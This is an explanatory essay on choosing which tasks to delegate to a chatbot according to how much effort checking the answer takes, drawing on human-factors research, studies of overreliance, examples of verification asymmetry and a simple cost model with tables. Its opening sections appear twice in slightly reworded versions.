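# Choosing which tasks to give a chatbot by how cheaply the answer can be checked

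## Handing a task to a chatbot and checking the result

Current chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Some of their answers are wrong, and no sign reliably distinguishes these from the right ones. A person with a task therefore has to decide whether to give it to a chatbot and how much effort to put into checking the result. A common piece of advice is to hand over tasks whose answers are easy to check and to be more hesitant about the rest.

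### Three requests

Someone remembers one scene from a film, two brothers stealing a hearse, and asks a chatbot for the title. The user can usually tell within a second or two whether the answer is right, because the right title reminds them of the poster and the actors. If it is wrong, they can send one more message to ask again.

A user has written a 300-word letter to their landlord about a broken boiler and asks a chatbot to cut it to 100 words. The chatbot may drop a date or soften a demand, but the user knows what the letter had to say and can notice the change by reading the short version, which takes under a minute.

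A third person takes a daily tablet, has just bought a painkiller, and asks whether it is safe to take them together. The chatbot might say yes, at the usual dose, or it might say no and describe an interaction. Both answers look plausible to someone without training in pharmacology, and this person can't tell which is right from memory or preference. To check, they would have to read the leaflets or ask a pharmacist, which is what they would have done without a chatbot.

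The film and the email are easy to judge for different reasons. The user remembers enough of the film to confirm its one right title, while the email has no single right version and its standard depends largely on what the user wants. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference) separately from verifiability (how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome).

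A chatbot's edits are also riskier and harder to check when the document is long. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional domains and found that even the strongest models tested damaged an average of 25% of a document's content by the end. The errors were sparse but severe, and they built up silently. Longer documents and more rounds of editing made the damage worse. A user can compare an edited 100-word email with the original from memory, but nobody can do that with a long contract after many rounds of changes, even if the request is much the same.

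### Delegation, checks and reliance

Delegation is giving a task, or part of one, to an AI system instead of doing it oneself. Tomašev and colleagues use the word for a sequence of decisions that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. An ordinary chatbot request transfers very little of these. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) describe the usual arrangement at work, in which the AI carries out the task and the human stays responsible for it. The person with the two medicines also stays responsible, since they will be taking the tablets.

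A check is anything a user does to find out whether an answer is right before acting on it, from a glance to a phone call. How easy a check is depends on the time, effort, money and knowledge it takes that particular user. A pharmacist could judge many answers about medicines roughly as fast as anyone else judges a film title. In a recognition check, the user can tell on sight whether the answer is right, from what they already know or want. Users can check the film and the email this way, but most can't do so for the medicines.

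Reliance means acting on a system's output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with automated systems, distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which it defines as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. A person may also half doubt a chatbot's answer about a painkiller and act on it anyway because the pharmacy is shut.

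Trust and checking also need separate terms because the evidence on how they relate is mixed. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found essentially no correlation (r = 0.01) between saying they trust the chatbot's answers and saying they double-check them. The survey had one question for each, and most respondents were students, so it could have missed a weak link. When Pyae dropped five people who had given identical answers throughout, the correlation moved to −0.12, still not statistically distinguishable from zero. In contrast, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), which tracked the web pages 199 people opened while answering quiz questions with a chatbot's help, lists prior trust in chatbots among the factors that drove the decision to check. Recorded behaviour seems better evidence than self-reports, though answering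 quiz questions at ten pence each differs from everyday use.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer from an AI, such as taking the two medicines after the chatbot wrongly calls them safe. Underreliance is rejecting a correct answer, such as putting up with a headache even though the chatbot rightly called the medicines safe. Underreliance is easy to overlook because the harm is only a missed benefit.

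Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use a broader definition of overreliance that includes delegating a decision one should not have delegated. When they classified 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, they counted reliance without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. This criterion concerns the user's conduct and does not mention whether the answer was wrong. Someone who takes tablets because of a correct answer they didn't check has not overrelied under the narrow definition, but the same habit will hurt them when the answer is wrong. The narrow definition has the advantage that experimenters can count the cases that meet it.

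Stakes are the loss that follows if someone acts on a wrong answer. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a separate property: drafting an email is reversible, unlike sending it. High-stakes answers often take a lot of work to check, as with the medicines, but low-stakes answers can too. Confirming a chatbot's account of how a street got its name may take an afternoon in an archive, even if the question came up in idle conversation and a wrong answer would do very little harm.

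### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

Checking a chatbot's answers matters more because the wrong ones don't look wrong. A language model produces false statements by the same process as true ones, in the same even prose. Errors were easier to see with many older tools, since a bad machine translation read badly and a failed search returned irrelevant pages. *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2022), published in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth. Narayanan and Kapoor tried ChatGPT on basic questions about information security and got answers that mostly sounded plausible and were mostly wrong. They warned that a user cannot tell when the chatbot is wrong "unless you already know the answer".

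Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, received thousands of incorrect ChatGPT answers within days. They looked like good answers, so experts had to vet them before the site could remove them. Within a week, the site banned ChatGPT answers. I think the episode is best understood as the loss of a signal, because the form of an answer no longer helped show whether it was good.

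## Handing a task to a chatbot and checking the result

A chatbot, as the word is now used, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Chatbots get some answers wrong, and there is no reliable sign of which ones. Someone with a task must therefore decide each time whether to give it to a chatbot and how much effort to put into checking the result. A common piece of advice is to hand over tasks whose answers are easy to check and to be more hesitant about the rest.

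### Three requests

Someone who remembers one scene from a film, such as two brothers stealing a hearse, can ask a chatbot for the title. They can usually tell within a second or two whether the answer is right, because the title either reminds them of the film's poster and actors or doesn't. If it is wrong, they only need to send one more message.

Suppose a user has written a 300-word letter to their landlord about a broken boiler and asks a chatbot to cut it to 100 words. The chatbot may drop a date or soften a demand, but the user knows what the letter needed to include and can spot the change by reading the short version, which takes under a minute.

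Another person takes a daily tablet, has just bought a painkiller, and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take the two together. The chatbot might say yes, at the usual dose, or say no and describe an interaction. Both answers look plausible to someone without training in pharmacology, and nothing this person remembers or wants can show which is right. To find out, they have to read the leaflets or ask a pharmacist, as they would have done without a chatbot.

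The film and the email are easy to judge for different reasons. The film has one right title, and the user remembers enough of the film to confirm it, while the email has no single right version and the user judges it largely by their own wishes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, accordingly lists subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference) separately from verifiability (how hard it is to validate the outcome and how many resources that takes).

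Length also matters. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional domains and found that even frontier models damaged an average of 25% of a document's content by the end. The errors were sparse but severe, and they built up silently. Longer documents and more rounds of editing made the damage worse. A user who asks a chatbot to "tidy this up for me" can check a 100-word email against the original from memory, but not a long contract after many rounds of changes.

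### Delegation, checks and reliance

Delegation is giving a task, or part of one, to an AI system instead of doing it oneself. Tomašev and colleagues use the word for a sequence of decisions that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. An ordinary chatbot request transfers very little of these. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe the usual arrangement at work, in which the AI carries out the task and the human stays responsible for it. The person with the two medicines also stays responsible, since they will be taking the tablets.

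A check is anything a user does to find out whether an answer is right before acting on it, from a glance to a phone call. Its cost is the time, effort, money and knowledge it takes that particular user. A pharmacist could judge many answers about medicines roughly as fast as anyone else judges a film title. In a recognition check, the user can tell on sight whether the answer is right, from what they already know or want. Users can check the film and the email this way, but most people can't check the medicines this way.

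Reliance means acting on the system's output, and it is easy to confuse with trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with automated systems, distinguishes the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. A person may also half doubt the answer about the painkiller and act on it anyway because the pharmacy is shut.

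Trust and checking also need separate terms because the evidence on how they relate is mixed. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found essentially no correlation (r = 0.01) between reported trust in the chatbot's answers and reported double-checking. The survey had one question for each, and most respondents were students, so it could have missed a weak link. When Pyae dropped five people who had given identical answers throughout, the correlation moved to −0.12, still not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked which web pages 199 people opened while answering quiz questions with a chatbot's help, and name prior trust in chatbots among the factors that drove the decision to check. Recorded behaviour seems better evidence here than self-reports, though quiz questions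 at ten pence each are not much like everyday use.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer from an AI, as when the chatbot wrongly calls the two medicines safe and the user takes them. Underreliance is rejecting a right answer, as when the chatbot rightly calls them safe but the user puts up with a headache. Underreliance is easy to overlook because the harm is only a missed benefit.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition of overreliance, which also includes delegating a decision that one should not have delegated. When Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues classified 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, they looked for reliance without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. This criterion concerns the user's conduct and doesn't mention whether the answer was wrong. Under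 the narrow definition, someone who takes the tablets because of a correct answer they didn't check has not overrelied, yet the same habit will hurt them when the answer is wrong. The narrow definition is useful in experiments because researchers can count the cases that meet it.

Stakes are the loss that follows if someone acts on a wrong answer. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a separate property, noting that drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not. High stakes and difficult checks often occur together, as with the medicines, but not always. Confirming a chatbot's account of how a street got its name may take an afternoon in an archive, but a wrong answer would do very little harm if the question came up in idle conversation.

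### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

Checking matters more because a chatbot's wrong answers don't look wrong. A language model produces false statements by the same process as true ones, and in the same even prose. In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, Narayanan and Kapoor (2022), in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth. They asked the chatbot basic questions about information security, and most of its answers were plausible-sounding bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They warned that you can't tell when the chatbot is wrong "unless you already know the answer".

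They also described how Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, received thousands of incorrect ChatGPT answers. These looked like good answers, so experts had to vet them before the site could remove them, and within a week the site banned ChatGPT answers. The style of an answer used to be weak evidence about its content, because writing like a competent programmer or pharmacist took some of the training of one. Readers lost that evidence because a chatbot can write in the same style whatever the content.

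Ibrahim and colleagues list the features that make current models' answers seem reliable: citations, tidy structure, assertive phrasing and a confident tone. These accompany fabricated statements as readily as true ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on answers containing expressions of certainty about 65% of the time, averaged across languages. Multiplying that rate by how often a model is overconfident gives a rough estimate of the risk that someone will rely on an overconfident answer. The risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, though now an old one.

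Better models make fewer mistakes, so each answer is less risky, but the remaining mistakes are not obviously easier to see. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected in 2022 that models were becoming convincing as fast as they were becoming accurate, which would make errors harder to spot, even for experts. They had no measurements of this, but their reasoning still applies to anyone who judges an answer by how it reads.

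### The rule and its two claims

More exactly, the rule is to delegate a task when checking the answer takes much less effort than producing it. This gap in effort is called verification asymmetry. It is huge for the film, which could take an evening of scrolling through lists of titles to find but only a moment to recognize. It is smaller for the email. For the medicines it nearly vanishes, because a proper check means reading the same leaflets and asking the same pharmacist as doing the job without a chatbot. The chatbot may still help the user work out what to ask.

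The rule could mean that people should choose tasks this way or that they do choose them this way, and the two claims need different evidence.

Choosing tasks by how easily the answer can be checked leaves out the chance that the AI is right and the size of the loss if it is wrong. Huang and colleagues include both in their model of a rational worker, who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker's payoff is the benefit if the task succeeds, minus the loss if it fails and the effort of any doing, checking and redoing. In this model, delegating doesn't require an easy check. A worker who is poor at detecting errors can sometimes do best for themselves by delegating without checking, even when this leaves the employer worse off.

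Another, older objection is that people regularly hand tasks they cannot check to doctors, mechanics and pharmacists. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by saying that a task that is hard to verify calls for either expensive oversight or a delegate who has earned a high degree of trust. If a chatbot had a pharmacist's record on drug interactions, and users had good reason to believe it did, the case for not asking it the medicines question would be much weaker. So the rule is strongest when a user has little idea how reliable the system is on the task.

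If the rule describes how people already behave, they should delegate more when checking takes little effort. Early evidence offers little support for this. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) draws on a framework that explains willingness to delegate by motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, with trust the strongest correlate. The framework doesn't list the effort of checking separately, though risk and trust may well reflect some of it. Huang and colleagues cite experiments and field studies in which workers relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. Yazan and colleagues found that the decision to check depended mainly on the user and much less on the answer, with some participants checking everything and others nothing.

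A person who departs from the rule may be making one of two mistakes, which Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*. In an appraisal error, someone misjudges the options, and in an action error, they knowingly pick the worse one. A user who accepts the answer about the painkiller because it reads like a leaflet is making an appraisal error. If they know they should ring the pharmacy and think it worth the trouble but still don't, they are making an action error, and better information about chatbots would help them little.

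### Where the rule came from

The vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant relying on automation too much, and disuse meant neglecting it, often because of too many false alarms. Abuse meant designers and managers automating a job without regard for the people left to supervise it. Parasuraman and Riley named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on use, and warned that large differences between individuals made use hard to predict.

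Lee and See give extreme examples of misuse and disuse of automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit they could have gained from them.

None of this is a rule for choosing which tasks to give a chatbot. A ship's crew continuously supervises one system doing one job, whereas a chatbot user receives finished text and may ask about a film in one message and a drug in the next. The user has to decide whether to delegate each request, so advice about which ones to choose becomes useful.

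Narayanan and Kapoor gave an early version of that advice. They said language models were already useful for three kinds of task: those where the user can easily check the answer, such as debugging; those where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction; and those where the training text contains a source of truth, such as translation. They thought health questions were a bad fit. On programming, they noted that a bug is generally easy to confirm once someone points it out, but that checking a whole generated program might take longer than writing it by hand.

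*AI basics*, an ACU library guide for students, reproduces a stricter early flowchart by Aleksander Tiulkanov. Under the flowchart, ChatGPT is unsafe for a task if the truth of the output matters and the user lacks the expertise to verify it. Users who have the expertise must still be willing to take full responsibility for any errors they miss. The chart treats the ability to verify as a yes-or-no question and doesn't account for how much effort verification takes.

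Narayanan and Kapoor gave this advice about a chatbot that had been public for a week, when they thought it "far from obvious" that people would soon use such tools in everyday life. Their comparison of effort still applies. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, restates it for present-day AI agents in *Management as AI superpower*. He weighs the time a person would need to do the task against the time it takes to request, wait for and evaluate the AI's attempt, given the chance that the attempt is good enough. If a task takes an hour by hand and checking the AI's work takes thirty minutes, he would delegate only when success is very likely. If it takes ten hours by hand, several hours spent on the AI's drafts can still be worth it.

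## Kinds of check and what each costs the user

The effort of checking an answer depends on the method. The user might judge the answer on sight, test it, look it up, redo the work, ask an expert, or act on it and see what happens. These methods run roughly from least to most demanding, though asking a nearby pharmacist may take less effort than spending an evening reading medical articles. Some answers need no check. Someone who asks for an opinion or for further thoughts on a subject has nothing to confirm, as Doshi and Moore (2025) point out in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, a scheme for classifying work that people share with AI.

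### Recognising the answer

Checking an answer by recognition takes seconds, but the user must already have something in memory to compare it with. Recognising an item as the right one is usually easier than producing it from memory, which psychologists call recall. For *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), Roger Brown and David McNeill read students the definitions of rare words. Students who felt sure they knew a word but couldn't produce it could often give its first letter or number of syllables, and they often recognised the word when they heard it.

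Someone who has forgotten a film's title is in the same position as those students, unlike someone who never knew it. If a person asks a chatbot to identify a film they have never seen from a friend's description, either no title will seem familiar or several will. Recognition is partly a feeling of familiarity, and a famous title can feel familiar whether or not it is the right one.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured a similar gap in language models. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them repeatedly during training. The models learned to tell correct statements of a fact from wrong ones before they could state the fact themselves. Davidson and colleagues then asked commercial models about real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could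 neither give nor judge answers on subjects people had written very little about. With more coverage they could judge answers, and with still more they could also give them. Human recognition seems similar in that it needs some exposure, though less than recall does.

How well recognition works also depends on how plausible the wrong answer is. Davidson and colleagues note that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London", and a chatbot's mistakes are usually plausible, like "London". A user relying on recognition can also accept an answer that used to be right. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A person who remembers an old tax threshold might similarly approve an outdated answer.

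### Testing the answer against conditions

A user can sometimes check an answer they wouldn't recognise as correct on sight, because the question sets conditions that the answer must meet. Solving a Sudoku involves trying digits, working out what each one rules out, and often backtracking. To check a completed grid, the user only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are unchanged. This takes a minute or two and requires no skill beyond knowing the rules. A user who forgets to check the clues could accept a correctly filled grid that solves a different puzzle.

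Sudoku is the standard example of verification asymmetry, but the gap between solving and checking can be far larger. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second.

A quick check may still require a lot of knowledge, as a recent case from mathematics shows. The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, that if a certain kind of formula can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. To check it, a mathematician calculates one quantity, the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and confirms that three different inputs give the same output. In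 *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao called this check extremely quick and thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to have found the formula. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) provides a computer-checked verification dated the day of the announcement. Anyone with a pocket calculator can test the three inputs, but calculating the determinant requires some calculus, and understanding why the two results together refute the conjecture requires more mathematical knowledge.

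Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared how much work AI search agents do to find an answer and to check one. These agents answer a question by repeatedly searching the web and reading pages. The paper used BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. One question asks for a video game from 1992 and gives clues about other games in its series, such as that the first appeared in a record book and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent may have to look through many games to find the right one, but once it has a candidate, it only has to look up each clue. In October 2025, the open model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls on average to find an answer and 18 to check one.

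The gap was smaller for the other two models in the study, which used 32 and 28 calls to find an answer and 11 each to verify it. On GAIA, whose questions took less searching, one of them used 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to verify it. These counts don't show whether the checks reached the right verdict, but another of Zeng and colleagues' experiments suggests that the checks were informative. When GLM-4.5 tried each BrowseComp question eight times, its most common answer was right 35.7% of the time. Increasing this to 32 attempts took about 560 more calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Having a second agent score the original eight answers took about 100 more calls and raised accuracy to 45%.

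Testing a program or a spreadsheet formula usually means running it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says that engineers take years to write a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly check whether it works. Zeng and colleagues instead use code as an example of work that is hard to check, since confirming that a program has no security holes can take a full audit. They disagree because they have different errors in mind. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether a stranger could read their private messages.

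A test misses whatever the tester didn't think to check for. Doshi and Moore describe code for an economic model that runs without errors even though the AI has built in the wrong assumptions about the market. Even mathematicians who use Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, have this problem. Bill Gasarch, in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that someone may mistranslate a theorem into Lean, which may then confirm a proof of something they didn't mean.

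Tests also take time to prepare. Wei notes that reading code to check it is tedious, but that anyone with good test cases can check a new program quickly. Preparing them is worthwhile for a task that comes up every week. Someone who has a chatbot sort their receipts could sort twenty by hand once and reuse them as a test whenever they change the instructions. For a single request, preparing the test may take longer than doing the job.

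### Looking it up

If the user can neither recognise nor test an answer, they can compare it with a source they trust. Checking the year of a treaty this way takes about a minute. It takes longer when the user doesn't know which source to trust, what to search for or how to read what they find. For example, a medicine leaflet may list an interaction under the name of a drug class, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know that their tablet belongs to that class.

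Claims have to be looked up one at a time, so longer answers take longer to check. An essay with forty factual statements would take two hours to check at three minutes each, while a chatbot writes it in under a minute. According to Wei, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, even when the writer is a person. Scientific papers are a worse case. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, advises people never to "pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He writes that AI now generates a full paper in minutes, including figures and citations, and that each one takes a reviewer hours.

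Lookups are also poor at catching omissions. A chatbot's summary of a contract can leave out the cancellation fee even if every sentence in it matches the contract. To notice the omission, the user has to read the contract and check whether the summary covers it.

### Doing the work again

Calculations often have no conditions to test and no source to consult, so the remaining check is to repeat them. The usual example is multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The product of two 100-by-100 matrices has 10,000 entries, and each entry is the sum of 100 products, so the calculation takes a million multiplications. Checking it directly takes another million, because every entry must be calculated again.

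Computer scientists have known since the 1970s how to check a matrix product with less work than calculating it, although *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) states that there is no shortcut. To check whether A times B equals C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. That takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. The two results always agree if C is right and disagree at least half the time if it is wrong, so a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds with fresh random columns. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full calculation.

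Some everyday calculations can be checked in a similar way. A person who has asked a chatbot to split a restaurant bill can add up the shares and see whether they match the total, without recalculating each share. This misses errors that cancel out, such as charging one friend for another's wine.

Checking an answer by redoing the work without a shortcut takes as much effort as never delegating it, and the user gains only a second opinion. This check also misses any error that comes from a misunderstanding the user shares with the chatbot. For example, if both wrongly assume that a quoted price includes tax, their totals will agree but be wrong.

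Users can also have a chatbot redo or check the work, which takes almost no effort. Lu and colleagues tested 37 language models on nine sets of problems and found that the models tended to accept wrong solutions that they or a closely related model had produced. Checks by a model from a different family improved results more. The models tested are older, but the finding suggests that another company's chatbot would give a better second opinion.

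### Asking an expert

An expert can often recognise or look up what the user can't. The user still has to know which kind of expert to ask and what to tell them. If a customer tells a pharmacist about a daily tablet and a painkiller but not about a herbal remedy they also take, the pharmacist may approve a dangerous combination.

The cost of having a professional check an answer varies widely, as does the time it takes. A pharmacist's advice is often free and takes ten minutes, while a solicitor may charge for an hour and have no appointments until next week. Some of the work may also fall on other people, as it did on the experts at Stack Overflow.

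### Waiting for the outcome

The last option is to act on the answer and see what happens. This takes no knowledge and hardly any effort, but the user suffers the whole loss if the answer is wrong. It is a good way to check advice about restarting a frozen phone, but it should not be used to check whether a wild mushroom is edible, because a wrong answer could poison the user.

Even a user who waits to see how an answer turns out may learn little. Wei observes that anyone can propose a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, but that it would take years to verify whether it benefits people in general. Someone who tries it and feels better after a month can't tell whether the diet or the warmer weather helped. A bad answer can also be followed by a good outcome. Two medicines that interact badly may harm only some of the people who take them together, so someone who feels fine afterwards hasn't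 shown that the chatbot was right to call them safe.

### Why some answers are easier to check than to produce

Davidson and colleagues separate three sources of verification asymmetry. Factual asymmetry arises because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, as with the film title. Computational asymmetry arises when finding a solution takes a long search but testing one doesn't, as with the Sudoku. Aesthetic asymmetry arises when people can judge quality they couldn't produce. For example, they can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it or explain what makes it great.

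Factual checks are the most fragile kind, because users can't do them when they don't know enough about the subject. Lu and colleagues found something similar in language models. Checking improved results most on logic and mathematics problems, and less on questions about science and general knowledge, where judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one.

The computational kind doesn't depend on remembering the answer, but its mathematical basis isn't fully settled. Nobody has proved that puzzles like Sudoku are harder to solve than to check, although Davidson and colleagues write that solving many problems is provably harder than checking a solution. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity,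 calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics. His example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one. Fortnow believes that no fast method exists, and so do most computer scientists, according to Basu and Sabin in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026).

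An OpenAI preprint of November 2026 reports a proof that the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows at least as fast as n to the power 2.25, whereas the work of randomly checking the product grows only as n². OpenAI says it has formalised the main result in Lean, and Maier (2026) explains it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Neither result matters much to an ordinary user. A computer can fill in a newspaper Sudoku or multiply two 100-by-100 matrices in a fraction of a second, so the relevant measure is the effort for a particular person with the tools they have.

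An answer to an aesthetic task can be easy to check even though no fact makes it right. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls arithmetic fully verifiable because the question fixes the answer. He calls medical diagnosis "ideally verifiable" because further information, such as more tests, could settle it, and creative writing unverifiable because its quality depends on taste. The order of difficulty may be different for users, who can decide in ten seconds whether they like a birthday poem for their sister but may be unable to confirm a diagnosis on their own.

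### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have a similar classification for things people buy. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover only by using the product, such as the taste of tinned tuna. Economists call a product a search good if the first kind matters most and an experience good if the second does. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after the purchase. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so they can't tell whether they needed the operation.

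Acting on a chatbot's answer corresponds to buying a product. The film title and the shortened email are search goods, because the user can judge them before acting on them. A soup recipe is an experience good, because the cook can judge it only after making and tasting the soup. The answer about the two medicines is a credence good for most people, as is much advice about law and tax. Someone who claims a deduction on a chatbot's advice and never hears from the tax office still doesn't know whether they were entitled to it.

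The same answer can belong to different categories for different people. The answer about medicines is often a search good for a pharmacist, who can judge it before anyone takes a tablet. An answer can also belong to more than one category for the same person. The cook learns from one dinner whether the soup tastes good, but not whether eating it every day is healthy.

Buyers of credence goods usually rely on licences, reputations and second opinions. A surgeon or mechanic who both diagnoses the problem and sells the repair can profit from an unnecessary one. A chatbot usually doesn't profit from recommending an unnecessary repair, but its mistakes are just as hard for the user to detect.

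### Ten everyday requests

In the table below, an adequate check is one that would catch the errors most likely to do harm. The times are rough estimates.

| Request | Cheapest adequate check for a novice | Cheapest adequate check for an expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name a half-remembered film | Recognise the title, or look at the poster if unsure: seconds | The same |
| Cut one's own email to 100 words | Read the short version: under a minute | The same |
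| Give the year of a treaty | Look it up in an encyclopedia: a minute | Recognise it: seconds |
| Write a spreadsheet formula for monthly totals | Add up one month by hand and compare: a few minutes | Read the formula and try it on a month with blank cells: a minute |
| Suggest a recipe for lentil soup | Cook it: an hour | Read the quantities and cooking times: a minute |
| Translate a message to a hotel in Japan | Ask someone who reads Japanese: minutes to a day | Read both versions: under a minute |
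| Summarise a 40-page report | Read the report: an hour or more | Read the summary, if they already know the report well: a few minutes |
| Say whether two medicines are safe together | Ask a pharmacist: ten minutes | Recognise common pairs and look up the rest: seconds to minutes |
| Say whether a tenancy clause allows a rent increase | Ask a tenants' advice service or a solicitor: hours to days | Read the clause alongside the current law: several minutes |
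| Write a login page for a small firm's website | Pay for a security review: days | Review the code and run security tests: hours to days |

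## When delegating saves effort once checking is counted

A person can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the answer, or delegate it and accept the answer unchecked. The best choice depends on how much effort checking takes, how long the task takes by hand, how often the AI is wrong, how many errors a check catches, and how serious an error would be.

### Three courses and their costs

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand and the result is always right. Prompting an AI takes 2 minutes, and its answer is right 80% of the time. A check takes c minutes, catches 90% of errors and never rejects a right answer. A user who catches an error does the task by hand. A missed error leads to a loss of L minutes, counting any harm as the number of minutes the user would give up to avoid it.

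Doing the task by hand takes 30 minutes. Writing a prompt takes 2 minutes, and one answer in five is wrong. Delegating without a check therefore takes an average of 2 + 0.2L minutes, where L is the loss from an uncaught error, measured in minutes. A check adds c minutes. The user catches an error in 18% of tasks and redoes the work, which adds an average of 5.4 minutes, and misses an error in 2% of tasks, which adds 0.02L. The average total with a check is 7.4 + c + 0.02L minutes.

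If a check takes 20 minutes and a missed error wastes 60, the user spends an average of 14 minutes by accepting the answer unchecked, 28.6 by checking it, and 30 by working by hand, so accepting it unchecked is the best choice. If a missed error wastes 300 minutes, the averages are 62 unchecked, 33.4 checked, and still 30 by hand, so working by hand is best. The table shows which option takes the least time for other values, with its average in minutes.

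| Length of the check | A missed error costs 60 minutes | A missed error costs 300 minutes | A missed error costs 1,200 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | Delegate and check: 10.6 | Delegate and check: 15.4 | By hand: 30 |
| 10 minutes | Delegate unchecked: 14 | Delegate and check: 23.4 | By hand: 30 |
| 20 minutes | Delegate unchecked: 14 | By hand: 30 | By hand: 30 |

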